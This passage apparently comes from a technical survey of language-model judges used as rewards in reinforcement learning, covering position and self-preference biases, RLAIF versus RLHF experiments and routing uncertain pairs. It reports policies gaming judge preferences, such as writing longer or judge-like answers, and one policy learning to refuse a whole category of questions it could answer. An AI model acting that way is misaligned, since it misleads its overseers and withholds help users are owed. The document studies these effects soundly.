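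The order of the options can affect stronger judges' choices even when they can find the flaw in the worse option. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a machine-learning paper and a version with a planted flaw. Models often chose correctly in only one order, usually with the original paper first. In those cases, the more capable models' explanations identified the flaw over 86% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6's did so 92% of the time.

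Some published rates of position bias are too high because researchers used a common shortcut, which reads the verdict from the probabilities of the judge's first token instead of letting the judge write a full judgement. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges did not begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On those pairs, the shortcut returned whichever answer came first. Using the shortcut changed measured position bias by as much as 42 points, but changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions.

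### Text by the judge or a related model

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported that self-preference correlated with a model's ability to recognise its own news summaries. But a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two. They recorded the probability that the judge voted for it. They then replaced it with another model's answer, also worse than the alternative, and recorded the probability again. Self-preference is the difference:

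P(judge votes for its own worse answer) − P(judge votes for another model's worse answer)

On AlpacaEval prompts, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own worse answers an average probability of 37.6%. This was only 4.9 points more than it gave other models' worse answers, so most of the 37.6% does not reflect self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues re-ran four earlier studies with this comparison as a control, about half of the effects lost statistical significance. Some remained substantial, including 11.9 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 22.9 for Gemma 2 9B on AlpacaEval. There was little sign that letting the judge reason first reduced the bias.

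Studies of newer models disagree on whether judges favor their own outputs. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found no significant self-preference after accounting for quality, although the judges differed a lot. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked the same answers. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect, and revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it by only about 8%. The results may differ because the ten judges rated selections that they or other models had made, so a preference for their own wording had less chance to affect the ratings.

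Judges also favour text by related models. Awuni and colleagues tested judges on answers from four model families, without showing any judge its own answers. Comparing different judges' votes on the same answers is a fairer measure of this bias than comparing one judge's votes for its own family and for others, which mixes bias with answer quality. On the second measure, the Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62% of the available votes and other families 46% on average, an apparent bias of 16 points, while the Yi judge showed no bias. These results partly reflect quality, because Qwen's answers were the best in the group and Yi's the worst.

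| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) The average is 6.7 points, and Yi's bias is now as large as Qwen's. On a subset of pairs with human labels, controlling for which answer people preferred did not reduce the effect. Familiar wording may explain much of the effect. Judges gave each token of their own family's text about twice the probability they gave each token of other families' text, and accounting for this shrank the estimated effect by 61%.

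A related problem, preference leakage, arises when the judge, or a model closely related to it, helped produce the policy's training data. The policy has then learned from text like the judge's own, and the judge may score it higher because of that resemblance, even if the judge has never seen the policy's answers before.

### Formatting and confident tone

Judge bias toward formatting or confident wording is harder to test for than bias toward answer order. Swapping two answers leaves both unchanged, but turning a paragraph into a list can make it easier to use, and replacing a hedged sentence with a confident one changes its claim. A judge that changes its verdict after such edits is therefore not always mistaken. The Arena-Hard test with extra Markdown had the same problem because the model had to write new answers, which could differ in more than formatting.

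An irrelevant sign of authority is a cleaner test of judge bias because it adds nothing to the argument. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* cites 2024 experiments by Chen and colleagues in which such cues influenced both human and model judges. Training a reward model on human labels would therefore not necessarily remove this bias.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes the same tendency in LLM judges of code. The judges gave too much credit for clear names, tidy structure and descriptive comments, and too little weight to defects that would appear only when the code ran. The paper is a field report on one family of models, and another model supplied most of the reference scores, so it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

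### Expert prose and AI prose

Meta's research on "AI slop", meaning fluent but poor machine-written text, tested judges on a more demanding kind of style. Meta published it on its RAM research blog in September 2026 and in more detail that October in *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The team removed one section from each of a set of well-written computer-science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 write a replacement of about the same length. The same two models then judged each replacement against the original, with the pair presented in both orders.

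The judges preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote it and which model judged. When GPT-5.6 set up a standard way of writing rubrics for each paper, the AI-written section got the higher score every time. These rubrics listed the claims and results a section should convey. Replacements gained points for squeezing the whole paper into one section, and originals lost points for details their authors had deliberately left out.

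These verdicts are wrong only if the originals were better. That is plausible for carefully chosen papers, but the team did not have independent readers compare the originals and replacements without knowing which was which.

The proposed remedy is to learn rubrics from expert writing. A model repeatedly revises the instructions for writing rubrics, looking for criteria that score the expert's text above the AI's. In a trial with eight training papers and five validation papers, the expert's average lead over the AI on the validation papers rose from −4.2 to +2.76. The team then trains a policy on these rubrics with GRPO, learns new rubrics against the improved policy, and repeats.

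This search could succeed by finding marks of human authorship instead of quality. Meta's Li and colleagues told the model to avoid "superficial tells", and the resulting criteria reward selection and economy, which are real virtues. The human lead over GPT-5.6 was also larger for well-written papers (1.39) than for poorly written ones (0.37). But rubrics learned from good papers would favour text resembling good papers whether the rubrics measured quality or human authorship.

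The team trained Qwen3.5-27B with a much larger Qwen model as the training judge and GPT-5.6 as the evaluating judge. On a scale where the human originals score 10, the policy's score for paper sections rose from 8.1 to 9.6. This score is the lowest of the policy's scores on three sets of learned rubrics, two of which the team had used in training. On Wikipedia sections, training raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0.

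The only human evidence for the remedy is 38 blind comparisons, all made by the researchers themselves. They preferred the trained policy to the starting model in 16 of 18 comparisons on sections of their own papers and in 19 of 20 on stories. These results are very unlikely to be chance, but the researchers were judging a method they had designed. They also compared the policy only with its starting model, so the results don't establish whether the learned rubrics beat ordinary ones or whether the policy writes as well as an expert. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) contrasts this evidence with a post in which Jason Weston, one of the paper's senior authors, claimed to have "solved the AI slop problem".

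The repaired judge also missed an obvious change in style. In the story experiment, training raised the policy's average sentence length from 13 to 27 words, compared with 17 in the human stories. Adding a short program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths, punctuation and similar features brought the average down to 20, but the rubric score was 8.2 both with and without the program.

### Errors the judge could not avoid itself

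A judge has trouble marking answers to questions it cannot answer itself. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* calls this capability bias. Researchers can test for it by using questions with known answers and hiding those answers from the judge.

In Roytburg and colleagues' control, Qwen2.5-7B voted for worse answers mostly because it failed to recognize that they were worse, regardless of who had written them. Newer judges of similar size have the same weakness. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, had Qwen3.5-9B grade short factual answers without an answer key. At its normal threshold, it accepted 70–80% of the answers from two untrained policies, including many wrong ones.

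A judge related to the policy is a particular concern here, since it may share the policy's false beliefs.

### What a policy takes from its judge

A biased verdict on one rollout matters little unless it changes how the policy answers other prompts. Yue and Vance tested whether it does in 814 training runs with two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The policies could answer each factual question or reply "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. Each run trained the policy on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others.

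A judge's mistakes about single answers mostly affected the policy's answers to the training questions. On those questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was 3 points. Little of the judge's knowledge carried over either, since training with a correct answer key or a much stronger judge corrected only about one more answer in a hundred on new questions. A reward can only reinforce answers the policy already produces, and no judge is available when the policy answers a new question.

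Policies did learn a judge's mistakes when these covered a whole category. With lenient judges, the policies never learned to say "I don't know", so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, the Qwen judge accepted an answer only if it gave it more than a 98% chance of being correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer only 96%. It also rejected eleven of Llama's twelve correct answers about capitals of former states in the training set. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals that it had previously got right, but it still named nearly all the capitals of present-day states.

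Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by taking another judge's recorded verdicts and changing only the twelve. With all twelve accepted, Llama refused to name 31% of the unseen former-state capitals. It refused 85% with four rejected and 97% with all twelve rejected. Llama had not lost the facts, because when the team blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal that Llama had largely stopped answering one category of question.

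Preferences about form also carried over to new questions, because a policy can make any answer longer or tidier. In all eight runs with a scorer that favoured long answers, the policy wrote longer answers to new questions. For essays and advice, these preferences probably matter more than mistaken verdicts, because a judge that rewards confident bullet points can train the policy to use them everywhere, whereas a mistaken verdict on one list of career ideas may affect little else. But Yue and Vance did not test open-ended writing, and in one attempt with a different task the judges' mistakes did not cluster by category.

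### Judging both orders and training against bias

Judging each pair in both orders, as RLLM does, cancels a simple preference for one position but loses information. Awuni and colleagues point out that a pair whose winner changes with the order becomes a tie, which erases any real preference on that pair.

Zarei and colleagues let the judge declare a tie. On its own, this made verdicts less consistent in six of eight settings, because judges often called a tie with the responses in one order and named a winner when they were swapped. The tie option worked better when the judge scored four criteria separately and first wrote an analysis of each. Inconsistency was then 44–65% lower than with the same criteria but no analysis or tie option. But the judges now called a tie in both orders on 51–67% of comparisons, and named the same winner in both on only 9–29%. Reporting this many ties may be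 honest in an evaluation, but the verdicts are little use as a reward for GRPO. Zarei and colleagues also had no human labels, so they could not check whether the more consistent verdicts were more accurate.

Developers can also train the judge to resist bias. JudgeLM uses special training and reference answers to counter biases of position, knowledge and format. J1 used a stricter reward for judging correctly in both orders of the answers being compared, but this brought only a modest gain.

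### Panels and judges from other families

A panel of judges helps if its members make different mistakes. If five judges each err on 20% of answers, independently of one another, a majority of them will be wrong on about 6%. If they all err on the same answers, the majority will still be wrong on 20%.

Yue and Vance compared four judges from four developers and found that they tended to reject the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about former states. The policies trained on that vote refused to answer 85% and 95% of the questions about former states' capitals that they had previously answered correctly.

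Panels are better suited to reducing biases that differ between judges, such as a preference for outputs from the judge's own model family. But Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of families on a panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel that represented each family equally.

Using a judge from another family removes the same-family advantage, but not the errors that families share. In GRPO training, a same-family bonus cancels out if every rollout in a group receives it equally. But a judge that favours familiar wording will give some rollouts a larger bonus than others, and the policy will learn to write more like the judge. In evaluation, a judge from the same family may then reward that wording again, and the bonus won't cancel out if the baseline comes from a different family.

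Using the same model family for the policy, the training judge and the evaluating judge can therefore inflate a result without any improvement that readers would notice. The 6.7-point advantage that Awuni and colleagues measured is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the AlpacaEval top ten they examined. The median gap was 1.09 points.

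## Training experiments that compare model rewards with human-feedback rewards

A biased language-model judge may still train a better policy than a reward model fitted to human choices, because that reward model has biases too. Since 2022, researchers have tested this directly by training copies of one policy, some with rewards from a model and some with rewards from human feedback, and comparing their answers. Early experiments used human readers to compare the answers, while recent ones mostly use language models. The experiments also differ in who supplied the preferences and in whether the reward came from a scalar reward model or directly from a judge.

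### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. In the first stage, the policy answered prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, then criticised each answer against a written principle and rewrote it. The team then trained the policy to imitate the rewrites.

In the second stage, the policy wrote two answers to each prompt, and a language model chose between them according to a principle drawn from a list of 16. The labels were the probabilities that the model gave to each answer, such as 70% for one and 30% for the other. In one version, the model reasoned before choosing, which pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so the team had to limit them to between 40% and 60%. The team then trained a scalar reward model on the labels, and the rest of the training resembled InstructGPT's.

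People still supplied about 135,000 comparisons for helpfulness, while a model labelled about 183,000 comparisons for harmlessness. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as reducing reliance on human labels for harmlessness, which is a narrower claim than saying it replaces human feedback. Crowdworkers who compared the models found the new ones less harmful than models trained only on human labels, and about as helpful. But the new models had also gone through the rewriting stage, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the model's labels.

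### RLAIF and RLHF with human readers

Lee and colleagues at Google ran a cleaner comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They started with a small PaLM 2 model already trained to imitate example answers. They fitted one scalar reward model to human comparisons and another to labels from a much larger PaLM 2, then trained a copy of the small model with each. Human readers compared the answers.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
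|---|---|---|
| AI labels preferred to imitation only | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels preferred to imitation only | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 52% |

Training on AI labels and training on human labels gave nearly equal results. On a separate harmlessness test, readers judged 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels, and 64% after imitation only.

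The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that RLAIF can match RLHF on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost. Another review, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is more cautious and calls RLAIF competitive in some settings. The cautious wording seems safer for essays or long advice, because a summary of a Reddit post is short and a reader can check it against the post.

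Lee and colleagues also trained a policy without a reward model. A small PaLM 2 model scored each summary from 1 to 10 during training, and its expected score over the ten options was the reward. Readers preferred this policy's summaries 60% of the time over those of a policy whose reward model had learned from labels by a PaLM 2 model of the same size. This is likely because a reward model learns from a fixed set of answers and grows less reliable as the policy's answers become less like them. The PaLM 2 judge gave scores without written explanations, so the gain came from direct scoring rather than written reasoning.

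### When AI labels can stand in for human ones

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes RLAIF as replacing human feedback, sampled from P_human(A beats B), with AI feedback, sampled from P_AI(A beats B). The comparison between the two kinds of feedback therefore depends on how these probabilities differ.

Suppose the AI labels match human ones except that a random fraction f of them are flipped. Then

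P_AI = f + (1 − 2f) · P_human

If people prefer answer A 80% of the time and a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, A is preferred in 65% of the AI labels. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the hidden scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62, but A still ranks first. More labels can make up for the weaker signal. A systematic preference for long answers is worse because it can put B first, and more labels then only make the wrong ranking more certain.

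*AlpacaFarm* (2023), an earlier project by Dubois and colleagues, replaced crowdworkers with several prompted language models to make training methods cheaper to develop. The team flipped a quarter of the models' labels at random to add noise. It then ranked training methods twice, once with simulated labels and a simulated evaluation, and once with people doing both the labeling and the evaluation. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98.

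With human labels, too much optimisation eventually made the policy worse. The noisy simulated labels reproduced this effect, but labels from GPT-4 alone did not. *AlpacaFarm*'s main result, however, is about how methods rank against each other. Simulated labels can rank PPO correctly above a rival method and still produce a worse policy than human labels would.

### Is it only imitation of a stronger model?

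Sharma and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. In a common method, the policy first imitates answers from GPT-3.5 and then trains on preferences from GPT-4. The second stage improves the policy, but it is also the first stage that uses GPT-4. When the policy imitated GPT-4's answers from the start, imitation alone beat the existing two-stage methods. They concluded that nearly all the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from using a weaker model for the answers than for the preferences.

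The argument is persuasive wherever the judge is much stronger than the model the policy first imitated. But the evaluation may overstate the evidence for it, since GPT-4 also judged the results and could favour a policy that had learned to write like GPT-4. Shi and colleagues' experiments with reference answers also suggest that feedback can improve a policy beyond what imitation achieves. After Llama had imitated DeepSeek-V3, training on its own judgements, without references, raised its AlpacaEval score by almost 14 more points, even though the judge at that stage was no stronger than the policy.

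### RLLM on open-ended prompts

RLLM's open-ended runs also used a judge no stronger than the policy. Whitehouse and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 prompts from WildChat. One copy received rewards from an untrained Qwen3-1.7B, which compared the rollouts in pairs. Two others received rewards from Nexusflow's Athene and Skywork-Reward-V2, public scalar reward models with 8 billion parameters each. They trained the policies both in thinking mode, where the model reasons before it answers, and in non-thinking mode. They also repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B as both policy and judge.

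GPT-4o judged the AlpacaEval answers. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate, followed by the raw one.

| Source of the reward | 1.7B, thinking | 1.7B, non-thinking | 8B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.5 / 39.2 | 27.8 / 30.0 | 63.1 / 65.1 |
| Athene | 38.0 / 42.6 | 37.7 / 38.1 | 70.9 / 71.2 |
| Skywork-V2 | 43.0 / 47.2 | 34.9 / 40.0 | 68.6 / 72.3 |
| Judge | 43.9 / 49.2 | 41.4 / 43.7 | 71.4 / 77.1 |

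The judge has the highest score in every column, but its lead varies widely. For the small policy in thinking mode, it leads Skywork by 2.0 points on the raw win rate and 0.9 after length control. In non-thinking mode, its lead over Skywork grows from 3.7 to 6.5 points after length control, because more of the Skywork-trained policy's wins were due to longer responses. Athene is then second, 3.7 points behind the judge.

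Length makes the most difference for the 8B policy. The judge leads Athene by 5.9 points on the raw win rate, but by only 0.5 points after the length-control regression adjusts for longer answers.

Whitehouse and colleagues give no margins of error for AlpacaEval. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 44% is about 1.7 points if each verdict is either a win or a loss. The difference between two policies can be estimated somewhat more precisely because they answer the same prompts, but leads of 0.5 and 0.9 points are too small to mean much. A second training run might reverse them. The non-thinking result is much harder to attribute to chance in the choice of prompts. Meta's statement that RLLM "matches or outperforms RLHF" describes these results fairly.

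It is impressive that a 1.7-billion-parameter model with no training as a judge did at least as well as reward models over four times its size. Sharma and colleagues' objection doesn't apply here, since the policy had no stronger model to learn from.

The judge's success in thinking mode seems to depend largely on comparing answers in pairs. When the same judge scored one answer at a time, the policy reached 40.1 after length control and 46.2 on the raw measure, both below Skywork's figures, although Skywork also scores answers one at a time. Comparing each rollout with a single random pivot gave 41.0 and 42.8, and judging rollouts in threes gave 42.0 and 48.1. The version that narrowly beat Skywork compared every pair of rollouts, which takes 56 written judgements per prompt, while a scalar reward model needs eight scores.

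No person compared these answers. GPT-4o belongs to a different model family from the training judge, so it is unlikely to have favored answers simply because of a shared family. But any other preference it shares with Qwen can't be detected from GPT-4o's verdicts.

### What the label "RLHF" covers

Whitehouse and colleagues use the term RLHF only for the classical InstructGPT setup. Their baselines also use a scalar reward model but do not reproduce the whole setup.

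Skywork-V2 and a Qwen judge get their labels from different sources, but comparing them can't measure the value of human preferences, because AI supplied some of the preferences on both sides. Skywork-V2's labels came from a process called "human-AI synergy", in which people checked a smaller set of preferences and language models used those checked examples to label and filter millions of other pairs.

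The baseline reward models also weren't trained on comparisons of the policy's own answers. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank answers from the team's own models, whereas public reward models learned from answers by many other models. RLLM's maths experiments suggest that the source of the answers matters. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, averaged 43.4 on five benchmarks after training with a 32-billion-parameter judge that had learned from Qwen3-1.7B's answers. It averaged 41.1 with a judge trained on a Llama model's answers and 40.4 with one trained on Qwen3-8B's answers, both slightly below the 41.9 it averaged with an untrained judge. If scalar reward models behave similarly, one trained on comparisons of Qwen3-1.7B's answers could have been a stronger baseline.

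The untrained judge had no such training either, so the comparison is still a fair test of two options a developer could use as they are. It gives less evidence about why one worked better.

| Comparison | Source of the preferences | Form of the reward | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, two reward models | People, or a larger PaLM 2 | Scalar reward model in both | People |
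| Lee and colleagues, direct scoring | Small PaLM 2 in both | Scalar reward model, or direct score | People |
| RLLM and Skywork-V2 | People and AI together, or Qwen3-1.7B | Scalar reward model, or written pairwise judgement | GPT-4o |

Lee and colleagues changed the labels and the form of the reward separately, so they could attribute a difference to one or the other. RLLM changed both together, along with the size of the scorer and the number of answers it received at once.

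Zhang and colleagues, who turned preference data into multiple-choice questions, also use the term RLHF loosely. They apply it to training with URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, another public scalar reward model, so their gain over "RLHF" is likewise a gain over a single ready-made model.

A better experiment would have both people and a model label the same pairs of the policy's own answers. Each set of labels would be used to train a scalar reward model and a reasoning judge of the same size. Training a policy with each of these four would give four policies for people to compare. This would be expensive, mainly because of the human labels, but a fairly small policy would be enough.

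### The case for scalar reward models

Whitehouse and colleagues argue that scalar reward models are limited because they produce a score without intermediate reasoning. That may well matter for hard maths, where the scorer has to follow an argument. But for open-ended requests, there is good evidence that a policy can learn to reason usefully even when its reward model doesn't reason.

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) used a scalar reward model to train policies that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before each answer. They compared these with policies trained by ordinary RLHF, which answered straight away. Across about 40 training runs with Llama and Qwen models, reasoning before answering added 3 to 7 points on three chat benchmarks and 1 to 3 points on tests of creative writing and general knowledge. Their best 8-billion-parameter model scored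 above GPT-4o on chat and creative writing. A scalar score, with no explanation of why an answer was good, was enough to train the policies to plan usefully. However, these results are benchmark scores, with the usual weaknesses of model judges.

RLLM's own results are consistent with this. In thinking mode, the scalar reward model Skywork-V2 raised the small policy's length-controlled win rate by 5.5 points, which is most of the 6.4-point gain from the judge.

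A scalar reward model did better than a judge on writing in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the same roughly 13,000 prompts, with the same settings and training budget, and changed only the reward. The prompts covered explicit instructions, writing and decisions under uncertainty. The judge was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and the scalar reward model was again Skywork-V2.

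| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork-V2 | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Judge, overall rating only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Judge, rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Judge, rubric and overall rating | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| The same, plus checks by code | 69.2 | 59.3 |

IFEval uses a program to check whether responses follow explicit instructions, such as a word limit, so its scores don't depend on a judge's taste. GPT-4.1 scored WritingBench. The policy trained on the judge's overall rating scored 8.5 points higher than the policy trained on Skywork's rewards on IFEval, but 5.5 points lower on WritingBench. Viswanathan and colleagues found a similar split when they compared checklists with a scalar reward model.

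A plausible explanation is that a large set of preferences contains a lot of information about what makes prose pleasant to read, but little about whether a particular answer has exactly four paragraphs. An absolute rating from 0 to 10 may also be a poor way to distinguish between competent pieces of writing. Adding a rubric removed most of the judge's disadvantage on writing. The full combination, which used a judge, rubrics from GPT-5 and code to check explicit requirements, beat Skywork-V2 on both tests, though by only 0.6 points on writing. The judge had about four times as many parameters as the reward model.

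Each training step with the judge also took 80% longer than with a rule-based reward, or 44% longer when the policy wrote new answers while the judge was still scoring earlier ones. Using a smaller judge reduced the 44% to 8%. These figures don't include the cost of the separate machines that ran the judge.

### When GPT-5 sets the reward and marks the test

The experiment with the largest gap in favour of a judge also had the least independent evaluation. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on about 11,000 prompts from maths, programming, translation and general chat. It compared several rewards, including scores from GPT-5 and from two versions of Skywork-V2, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. GPT-5 then scored the policies' answers to 200 chat prompts, including answers from the policy trained on GPT-5's own scores.

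| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B, chat | Qwen3-8B, chat |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.0 | 71.7 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama version | 60.0 | 71.0 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen version | 65.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3 | 78.3 |

GPT-5 both provided the training rewards and scored the chat answers, so these chat scores partly measure how well the policy learned GPT-5's preferences. Qwen3-8B's answers were also 23% longer after training with GPT-5 than after training with the Qwen version of Skywork, and 73% longer than with the Llama version. The scores are not corrected for length.

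Favouritism can't explain the whole difference. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems marked by a program, Qwen3-8B scored 32.0 before training, 92.0 after training with GPT-5, and 0.0 after training with either version of Skywork-V2. The zero suggests that the model had stopped giving answers in a form the program could read, since an 8-billion-parameter model can do some school arithmetic. Whatever went wrong in the Skywork-V2 runs may also have made their chat answers worse, which would make them a weak baseline for chat regardless of who marked the answers.

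### Human judgement in the newer work

Weng and colleagues ran a small blind test in which three annotators without special training compared answers to 150 prompts, taken equally from Arena-Hard v2.0, a creative-writing benchmark and WritingBench. The annotators preferred the policy trained with the full combination of rewards on 50.7% of prompts and the starting model on 8.7%, with no preference on the rest. Excluding the prompts with no preference, the trained policy won about 85% of comparisons.

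This is decent evidence that training improved the answers. It doesn't help to choose between rewards, because the annotators never saw answers from the policy trained with Skywork-V2. Motwani and colleagues' story annotators had also compared a trained policy only with its starting model. A policy trained with almost any sensible reward can beat its starting model, so this comparison uses expensive annotator time on the easier question. We would have learned more about the choice of reward from even 150 comparisons between the judge's policy and Skywork's.

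Researchers can also train the judge on human preferences. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) collected preferences from professional screenwriters on more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. The screenwriters had marked only which continuation was better, so the team asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the reasoning. It kept a pair for this first stage only if Gemini chose the continuation the screenwriter preferred, whichever order the two were shown in.

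Only about 1,400 pairs passed, roughly a third of the total, while random guessing would have passed a quarter. A strong general model therefore predicted these screenwriters' preferences poorly, at least as the team prompted it, although some failures must come from pairs on which screenwriters themselves would disagree. This is a reason to be cautious about using an untrained judge to reward fiction, regardless of how GPT-4o rates the results.

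The team trained the judge by reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on new pairs for which several large models agreed in both orders. The judge matched human judgements of creativity 68% of the time. The team then used it to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen policy, and reports that this policy wrote better stories than the baselines, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and a model trained using GRPO with a Bradley–Terry scalar reward. The comparison with the GRPO baseline varied the form of the reward, but it again also varied the source of the preferences, because models had labelled the judge's extra pairs.

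### Sending only the uncertain pairs to a judge

A developer can use different scorers for different comparisons. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a fast reward model for most comparisons and sent the rest to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

Their reward model read two answers together and estimated the difference between their rewards. It had learned from about 6,800 human comparisons in a dataset called HelpSteer2-Preference. For each new pair, it also produced a measure of uncertainty,

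u = √( 1 + λ · φᵀΣφ )

φ is a vector that represents the prompt and the two answers, Σ records which directions in that vector space the training data covered poorly, and λ is a scaling factor. A pair unlike anything in the training data gets a high u. If u is above a threshold, the program sends the pair to the judge.

This measure leaves out uncertainty that comes from disagreement among people. If two lists of career ideas are equally good, people will split evenly between them, and the reward model should predict a difference near zero. A stronger judge can't resolve that disagreement, so there is little point in querying it. The judge is more useful when the reward model can't assess the responses reliably.

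The program then combines the two kinds of verdict into an advantage for each rollout, which is the average of its estimated reward differences from the other rollouts in the group. When the judge prefers an answer, the program treats that as a probability of 1 − ε and converts it into a reward difference of log((1 − ε)/ε), while a tie becomes a difference of 0.

In an example with invented numbers, a reward model compares three lists of career ideas, A, B and C. It scores A above B by 0.8 and above C by 1.2, both with high confidence, but its comparison of B and C is uncertain. The judge ranks C above B. If ε is 0.01, that verdict counts as a difference of 4.6 in C's favor.

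| Rollout | Differences from the other two | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.8, +1.2 | +1.0 |
| B | −0.8, −4.6 | −2.7 |
| C | −1.2, +4.6 | +1.7 |

C now has a higher advantage than A, even though the reward model rated A higher with high confidence and the judge never compared the two. A single comparison by the judge can therefore outweigh several by the reward model. That is reasonable if the judge is nearly always right, but a narrow preference from the judge counts as much as a clear one.

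On RM-Bench, a test whose response pairs often combine a subtle error with an attractive style, the reward model alone was correct on 68.0% of pairs and DeepSeek-R1 on 88.1%. Sending DeepSeek-R1 the 44% of pairs on which the reward model was most uncertain gave an accuracy of 81.9%, compared with 77.1% when the same number of pairs was chosen at random. The test took about 9 minutes with the reward model alone, 50 with the uncertain pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1, and 94 with every pair sent.

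The gains were much smaller when Xu and colleagues used the scheme to train Llama-3.1-8B on about 20,000 prompts.

| Pairs sent to the judge | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| None | 25.4 | 28.1 |
| 6.6%, most uncertain | 26.3 | 28.9 |
| 18.3%, most uncertain | 26.5 | 29.8 |
| 6.4%, at random | 25.7 | 26.5 |
| 17.5%, at random | 26.0 | 28.5 |

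The human-trained reward model provided about three points of the improvement on AlpacaEval, and the judge added about one. Nearly tripling the number of uncertain pairs sent to the judge added another 0.2. Sending 6.4% of pairs at random apparently lowered the Arena-Hard score by 1.6 points. Using a more accurate judge for some pairs should not make a policy worse, so that drop may be variation between runs. If so, the gains from routing are no larger than that variation, although the uncertain pairs did better than the random ones at each level of judge use. The team did not train a policy with every pair sent to DeepSeek-R1, so we can't tell how much of the judge's full benefit routing achieved.

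Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people instead, but they did not test this. These human labels would also be useful for retraining the reward model, because they would cover the kinds of answer that the policy now writes and the old data lacks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes related theoretical work from 2026, which identifies conditions under which a small set of good human labels, supplemented by plentiful but biased AI labels, can recover human preferences. The human labels are needed to estimate the AI's bias, which could not be detected from more labels by the same AI judge.

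## Gains on hard prompts and on creative writing

AlpacaEval gives one score for all its prompts, so a reward that helps with some requests and hurts with others can still look like a success. Arena-Hard v2.0 gives separate scores for hard prompts and creative writing, and training can raise one while lowering the other.

### How Arena-Hard chooses its prompts

Li and colleagues built the first version of Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts that visitors typed into Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, longer conversations and prompts that weren't in English, and used a program to sort the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt up to seven points, one each for asking for something specific, needing expert knowledge, having several parts, calling for problem-solving, calling for creativity, demanding technical accuracy and relating to real-world use. The team dropped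 every prompt with fewer than six points and every topic that averaged below five, then took two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

A "hard" prompt is therefore one that GPT-4 Turbo rates as drawing on many skills, regardless of how often models fail on it. High-scoring topics included game development and mathematical proofs, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low. The career prompt would probably earn points only for real-world use and perhaps creativity, so the filter would drop it.

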